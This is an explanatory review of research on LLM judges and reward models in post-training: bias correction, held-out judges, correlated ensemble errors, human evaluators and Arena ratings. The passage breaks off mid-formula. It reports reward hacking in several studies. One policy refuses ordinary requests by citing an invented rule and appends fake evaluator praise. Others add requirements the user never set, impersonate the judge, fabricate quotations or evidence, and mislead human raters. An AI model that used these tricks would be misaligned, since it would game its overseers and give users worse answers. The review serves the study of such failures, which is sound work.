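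Without human labels, a judge weaker than the models it evaluates can give a better model a lower score. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and evaluators use its answers as the answer key. A model that gets those questions right, plus another 5%, is 85% correct but scores 95%, because it also agrees with the judge on the 15% that both get wrong. If the model improves to 95% correct and still gets those questions right, its score falls to 85%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens for any models that are right on every yes-or-no question the judge gets right.

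In practice, the savings were usually below a factor of two. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the limit exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the limit came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts helped slightly.

The limit is less strict when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to eight. A judge trained specially for the task might achieve this. Dorner and colleagues point out that the result applies to any cheap source of labels, including crowdworkers who are less accurate than the policy they evaluate.

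### Removing a bias can hide real differences

Some developers try to remove bias at the source by telling the judge to ignore certain features. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using five increasingly strict prompts about citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 initially chose the one with added citations 85.8% of the time. Strict prompts turned most of these preferences into ties, the correct verdict for such pairs.

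The researchers then used 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer every time, so there was no harmful bias to remove.

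With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. With the strictest prompt, the figures fell to between 11% and 15% for these two judges and 2% for GPT-5.5. That prompt was a stress test, and a judge that calls two correct answers equal is arguably following its instructions. But all the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a developer who checked only for obvious errors would not have noticed the problem.

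Extra ties make an improved policy look less improved. Suppose a policy wins 70 of 100 comparisons and loses 30, and a stricter prompt turns 60% of both the wins and the losses into ties. Counting ties as half a win reduces the win rate from 70% to 58%. Leaving the ties out keeps it at 70%, but only 40 comparisons remain, so the margin of error grows from ±9 to ±14 points.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the extra ties by judging in two steps. The first call to the model rewrites each answer as a standard record that omits citations and lists the conclusion, the reasoning and any support the answer lacks. The second call compares the records. With this method, the three judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases. It cost more than five times as much as a single call. Part of the judging also happens in the first step, because the record already lists what is missing.

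Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, instead adjust the scores after judging. They alter something irrelevant, such as formatting, and measure how much the judge's scores change. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that such alterations will rarely change the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores still had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

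The guarantee covers only biases no larger than those measured. It comes from shrinking the scores, since the proof lets the evaluator add as little noise as they like. It doesn't make the ranking any fairer. Suppose two answers score 8 and 6, and better formatting is worth one point. Shrinking all scores tenfold reduces the effect of formatting to 0.1 points, but also the difference between the answers to 0.2.

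## Can a model fool a judge it was never trained against?

A held-out judge can reveal over-optimisation only if the tricks that work on the training judge fail on the held-out one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the tricks worked on both. The held-out scores rose along with the training scores, and the researchers found the problem by reading the answers.

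### The reasoning-judge experiment

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a simulated gold standard. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge.

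The policies were three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps against one of the small judges, and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the top score from their training judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Gold scores peaked higher and fell later with larger judges, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They also fell when the researchers added a KL penalty, at all four weights they tried.

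With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly to a high level. From the two curves alone, training would have seemed to work.

### What the policy had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped answering questions. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about personal habits, by citing a rule it had made up. It then added text that praised the refusal and could pass for an evaluator's comments. The researchers read about 100 of its responses and found this approach throughout.

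In the published example, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The judge already had instructions to check for answers written to manipulate the score and to rate them very poorly. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, eventually describing this specific trick, but the judge still missed it.

A person would have noticed the problem after reading a few answers, so developers who rely on a held-out judge still need to read a sample of the answers it scores highly, especially when scores rise suddenly.

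### The transfer to Arena-Hard

The researchers then tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 500 difficult prompts, mostly from areas such as software and maths, and 250 creative writing prompts. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. It had different instructions from the gold judge and compared each answer with a baseline model's answer, whereas the gold judge scored answers one at a time. The final score includes a statistical correction for length and markdown.

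The table shows the corrected scores. The baselines, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, score 50% by definition.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
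| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, which was still far above a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters.

The second row comes from a follow-up in which the training judge compared pairs of answers. The policy trained this way nearly matched o3 on both sets of prompts. Among other tricks, it added requirements that the user had never asked for and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other answer for not meeting them.

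Correcting for length and markdown could not remove this advantage, because neither feature was its main source. Without the correction, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, while the first scored slightly lower than it did with the correction.

Only the Llama policies did this well on Arena-Hard. The Qwen policies trained with reasoning judges scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

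### Why copying the judge's reasoning mattered

The researchers also varied how they trained the judges. The table shows agreement on 738 ordinary answers, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, distilled reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | High |
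| 4B, distilled reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | Fell |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally, at 85.94 and 85.10, but only the distilled one produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.72, also failed to produce such policies. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore did not predict the results of training.

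Longer reasoning had a similar effect to distillation. Judges that learned from versions of the gold judge's reasoning averaging 43 tokens produced policies with lower gold scores than judges that learned from versions averaging 200 tokens. Versions averaging 982 tokens gave the best results.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. But at least for the policy they inspected, a high gold score meant the policy had fooled the gold judge. A less encouraging explanation also fits the results: distillation may copy the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learns to fool the distilled judge also learns to fool the gold judge. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone probably had different weaknesses. Policies exploited those too, but this didn't fool the gold judge, whose scores correctly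 fell.

### Does deception transfer to another developer's judge?

The Arena-Hard result doesn't settle this question, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for reproducing judge-based benchmarks, notes that Arena-Hard's official leaderboard uses a judge from another developer, Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 instead because its results are easier to reproduce.

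Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies could learn to fool judges from three families when trained directly against them. Small Qwen policies solved school maths problems and were rewarded by judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The policies learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes in them. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

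Late in training, that judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted nearly all of them. Judges from the Llama and OLMo families accepted between 76% and 99%, so choosing a judge from another family doesn't remove the weakness. But each of these judges was scoring the policy trained against it, so the figures don't show whether an answer that fools one family's judge would also fool another's.

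### From constant answers to learned deception

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) showed that a fake model giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt could match or beat the leading models on judge-based benchmarks.

Many newer judges are harder to fool with empty answers. In tests that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama 3 70B accepted content-free answers as correct 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of meaningless answer on seven judges. A Qwen model from 2026 rejected almost all of them, as did xVerify, which has only half a billion parameters but was trained specifically to check answers. However, these judges had a correct answer to compare against, which judges of open-ended writing usually lack.

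The manipulation has also improved. Researchers designed the 2024 response, while Liu and colleagues' policies learned to manipulate judges through ordinary training, without being instructed to deceive.

### What makes a judge independent?

A held-out judge should come from a different model family than both the policy and the training judge. It should not have supplied the labels, reasoning or example answers used to train either of them. It also needs its own instructions, because judges that follow the same flawed instructions will make the same mistakes. For example, the three-judge rubric panel described earlier combined models from three developers but gave them all the training judges' rubrics.

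In *Who Judges Matters*, judges favored answers from other models in their own family, even when no judge graded its own answers. They also assigned about twice the probability to a typical token in those answers as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

A panel of judges from several developers can limit the effect of one judge's errors. *CoEval* (2026) ranked models with such a panel, then ranked them again without any judge from the same developer as the model it was scoring. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016.

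### Preference leakage

A policy from one model family can still pick up another family's style from its training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the bias that results when a judge is related to the model that wrote a policy's training answers.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the trained copies' answers. For each copy in a pair, the researchers calculated

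excess = (win rate from the related judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and averaged the two results to get the leakage score. Suppose two copies are equally good, but each gets a 62% win rate from its related judge and 38% from the other. The average is 50%, so the leakage score is 12/50, or 24%.

The table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. The policies were copies of Mistral 7B.

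| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row were older and weaker models, so the low score there may instead be due to noisier verdicts.

The score also can't show which judge is biased. Both copies' win rates come from the same comparisons, so apart from ties, the score measures only how far two judges disagree. When the judge and writer were the same model, every large score involved Gemini. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1% with one small model and 1.7% with another. Gemini may have been the main source of bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may tend to prefer similar outputs.

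Much of the preference seems to come from style. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. When asked to identify answers from the copies trained on their own writing, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three copies apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain detectable traces of which copy wrote them.

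Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the related model chose between training answers instead of writing them. This suggests that sharing a source of preference labels is less harmful than sharing a source of answers, at least for this bias. Judges can still learn mistakes from shared labels.

Developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on, so an outsider may be unable to rule out leakage. Li and colleagues found that telling a judge to avoid the bias didn't help. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced their measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

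### Nine judges, two effective votes

Even judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the most common choice among 100 people counted as the correct label.

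The number of effective votes is how many independent judges would be as informative as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every judge adds a full vote. If φ is 1, they all make identical mistakes and the panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

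At the same correlation, five judges are worth 1.95 votes and 100 judges 2.52. No number of judges can exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine panel members were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

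Choosing judges from different families barely helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli got a similar result, 1.99 votes, when the same judges chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench. On those pairs, the best judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%.

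*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so adding judges to a panel may help even less when the judges are better. Using a different kind of automatic judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial system of another type. The study couldn't determine how much of this overlap came from the judges and how much from human raters following unwritten conventions.

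None of these tests involved a policy trained to find shared mistakes. The correlation could be much higher on answers from such a policy.

### What can an ensemble guarantee?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how far best-of-n can exploit the average score of several judges. Suppose each judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between judges is φ. Leaving aside any constant bias on a prompt, the average amount by which the judges overrate the selected answer is at most

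σ × √(2 log n / effective votes)

For n = 1,000 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.7 points with one judge and would be 1.2 with nine independent judges. With Kohli's correlation, nine judges reduce it only to 2.5, and adding more could never bring it below 2.3.

The selected answer can also be worse than the best of the n answers, but on average by at most twice the limit above. In simulations, the shortfall never exceeded 12% of this doubled limit, so the guarantee is very loose.

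The guarantee also depends on the judges' errors staying within the assumed range on every answer the search produces. This is plausible for best-of-n with a fixed model, but the guarantee doesn't cover reinforcement learning that leads the policy to answers where the errors fall outside that range.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may overrate it by 5 points. Disagreement between judges shows only the errors they don't share, so a policy that fools every judge equally produces no disagreement.

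In a test on school maths problems, averaging the scores of five reward models selected a correct answer more often than using one, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 41% of prompts had a correct answer to select, so the results might differ with a stronger one.

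Detecting an error shared by all the judges in an ensemble requires an outside measure. One isn't enough, because its own random errors look like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures are enough if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They also derive a limit on overrating that can be calculated from such data, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

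Two more learned judges are a poor choice for the outside measures. When the researchers tried two from different families, the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a held-out judge and an exact check of the answer.

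## What do tasks with known answers show about judges and people?

Researchers can measure how far approval diverges from correctness by using tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems and multiple-choice questions. They train a policy to win the approval of a judge or reward model that has no access to the answer key, then grade the policy's answers against the key. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the policy has only become more convincing.

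Anyone who simply wanted a good maths model would train on the answer key. Researchers hide it to imitate tasks that don't have one.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the gap between a judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy, a:

gap = (1 − a) × (false positive rate) − a × (false negative rate)

The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers the policy gets wrong, because those are the only answers a judge can wrongly accept. A judge can overrate a policy that is right 25% of the time by up to 75 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10.

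### Small policies and judges without the answer key

In the October 2026 experiment on school maths from the previous section, Wang rewarded each policy according to how strongly its judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained 12 pairings of a judge with a policy of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and regularly tested each policy on 200 new problems. The table shows six pairings before training and after 150 steps.

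| Policy | Judge | Judge's acceptance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The largest average gain in accuracy at any time in any pairing was 3.7 points, or about one standard error for 200 problems.

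To check whether such short training could teach these policies much at all, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. On 500 problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the main experiment was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the best judge may have a cause other than the judge. But its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, which didn't happen when correctness was the reward.

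The answers that policies wrote during training made them seem to improve more than they did. Accuracy on those answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, including from 23% to 47% for the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The policies sampled each word of those answers at random, according to its probability. In tests on new problems, they always chose the most likely next word, and accuracy hardly changed. Wang checked four of the pairings and found that training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently.

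The marking program also made mistakes. An early version required a fixed marker before the final number, so it marked correct answers wrong when a policy stopped writing the marker. The improved version used the last number in the answer if there was no marker. Among 300 answers that this version marked wrong but the judge accepted, 17 were correct, and 12 of those came from one pairing.

### Better judges are harder to exploit

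Wang measured how deeply each policy exploited its judge by comparing the false positive rate (FPR) before and after training:

fooled fraction = (final FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% late in training, so the fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81.

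Policies exploited a judge less if it was good at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the judges scored the correct one higher 68% to 89% of the time. This ability had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also did better, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

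Twelve pairings aren't enough to determine what sets the speed of exploitation. It could depend on the judge's ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's. Wang had picked out two comparisons in advance, and both contradict the second explanation. In one, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was exploited about 3.5 times sooner. But across all 12 pairings, neither the judge's ability nor its advantage correlated clearly with speed. The pairings also share policies and judges, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and none of the judges could reason before answering.

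### Do larger models behave the same way?

Wang's models were tiny by current standards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment at Google DeepMind. The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems were like those in a competition for strong secondary-school students.

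This policy did learn some maths from its judge. Its accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66.7% and peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, the policy was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or another participant in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

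More capable policies can still exploit a judge, but they have less room to do so on tasks they usually get right. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on its own verdicts, without letting it reason before answering. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 points after training. Like Wang, Zhou ran a control that rewarded correct answers, and the gap hardly changed.

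### When people are the evaluators

In 2024, Wen and colleagues used this design to test people. Their policies had about 7 billion parameters. On questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, a policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Groups of readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. On programming problems, the policy wrote Python code that had to pass an average of 34 unit tests.

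The rewards during training were automatic. For reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on ChatbotArena votes. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) and 10 computing or electronics students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program, and could run their own tests on the code. They were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

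| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. False positives rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. In the first setup, evaluators' errors rose much more than their approval did, so they must also have rejected more correct answers. Their final error rate of 58.5% was worse than guessing.

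The false positive rates come from about 100 questions per setup that the policy got wrong both before and after training. If each answer had one evaluator, the margin of error on the increases would be about ±13 points, so the increases are clear but their size is uncertain. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the increases weren't due to a few gullible people.

After RLHF, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the policy wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

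Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the policies learned to mislead because of the flawed rewards, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The code also cut the policy's input to about 480 tokens, which left only the first part of the passage. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the paper's reproduction, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about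 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the ChatbotArena reward model, but gave both the reward model and the policy the whole passage. This required a newer Llama model that could read longer texts, and they also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. When they used the new model and prompts but kept the old restrictions on the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage.

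Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, because busy evaluators don't read long documents in full. That is true of many evaluators, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard and didn't mention these restrictions. A developer who noticed that the policy couldn't see the relevant text would normally fix the problem.

The reading results are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. They still show that people can be worse at spotting a policy's wrong answers after it is trained on plausibility alone, even when they have the full passage. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it's unknown whether the mistakes their more accurate policy still made had also become more convincing.

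The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off the ends of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment without the limits.

### Time limits, simulated rewards and small models

Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators with a three-minute limit had to skim it or search for the relevant part. The same limit applied before and after RLHF, so it can't by itself explain the rise in errors, but it may have made the policy's misleading answers harder to catch. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer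 limits.

The programming reward resembled human judgement fairly closely, even though it wasn't a model of human preferences. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

The small size of the policies is a more serious limitation. Kenton and colleagues showed that a much stronger policy can exploit an LLM judge, but they didn't test people. A stronger policy could make errors that are harder to notice, or it could make so few errors that it would gain little by misleading people. We can't tell from the 2024 results which effect is larger.

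### Can debate help a judge?

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate helps a weak judge. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, and another criticised it. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so it was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
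| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with a judge alone and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't require them to stop training at the right moment.

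But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to argue against correct solutions, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. With a weaker judge that couldn't reason step by step, the critic often made up quotations, and the judge tended to accept them as real.

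Another approach is to make the judge answer the question first. Zhou told a judge to recompute each solution before deciding, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing answers, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. Seeing the solution had apparently influenced the judge's earlier calculations.

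This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of these problems, while the policy, which wasn't allowed to reason, solved about 20%. On programming problems, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overrating of selected programs from 38 to 23 points, but raised a much smaller judge's overrating from 59 to 64.

### Can AI help people find errors?

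In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AI and human fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

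Showing raters the AI's search results and selected evidence raised it further, to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. But as raters gained practice, evidence alone eventually stopped helping, and the more directive forms of help made their verdicts worse.

A much broader study found that help can even make people less useful as an independent check. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers. The questions covered facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents, among other subjects. Without help, the raters' majority answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model.

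One form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from the model in random order, each with a short explanation. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The model errors that people could correct fell from 12.7% to about 7% of all questions. Greater accuracy on questions the model got right offset most of this loss.

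With the other form of help, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of these changes. Even so, an evaluator who agrees with the AI more often can look more accurate while catching fewer of its mistakes.

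### Does this apply to essays and advice?

We can't assume the effect is the same size for essays and advice, which have no answer key, as for maths or reading questions. Wen and colleagues expect the same problem on other tasks because evaluators still have limited time and knowledge. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence for this. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating, but in shopping tasks the model also more often made unsupported claims, used vague language and misled with technically true statements.

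The problem could be worse on these tasks. A maths judge can redo the calculation, but a judge of a legal argument or medical advice may have no independent way to settle a disagreement. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to recognise on subjective questions. Debate might therefore help less on those questions than it did in maths.

For some writing, though, readers' approval is part of what developers want. If readers enjoy a model's stories more after training, the stories have improved in at least one important way. Preferring a different ending isn't a mistake in the way that preferring the wrong answer to a sum is. The maths results are more relevant to advice, which can please someone and still harm them.

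Evaluators can check the parts of an open-ended answer that have right answers, such as quotations, calculations and factual claims. Jain and colleagues checked single sentences instead of whole responses because it was easier to establish whether a sentence was accurate. Evaluators can't tell from such checks whether an essay leaves out the main objection or gives good advice for the reader's situation. Even in maths, a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning.

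Researchers can also create known answers by planting errors, as *EduPanel* (2026) did with an AI judge that rated teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's correct ratings. Noticing an error often didn't change the experts' own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

The same method could test people who evaluate essays or advice. Researchers could change a fact, remove a necessary warning or reverse a conclusion, then count how often evaluators notice. A low detection rate would be a clear sign that their verdicts may be unreliable. A high rate would be weaker evidence that the verdicts can be trusted, because a policy trained on human approval may learn to make errors that are harder to notice than the planted ones.

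## What do leaderboards and live users' votes measure?

Answer keys and planted errors work only for questions that researchers have prepared. Live comparison sites let people ask their own questions and judge the answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from Berkeley and four other universities opened in May 2023. The site has been called Arena since January 2026, and a company now runs it.

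A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it.

### From votes to ratings

A simple average of each model's win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength β for each language model, and puts the results on a scale like that of chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, give the conversion as

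rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

The probability that model A beats model B is then

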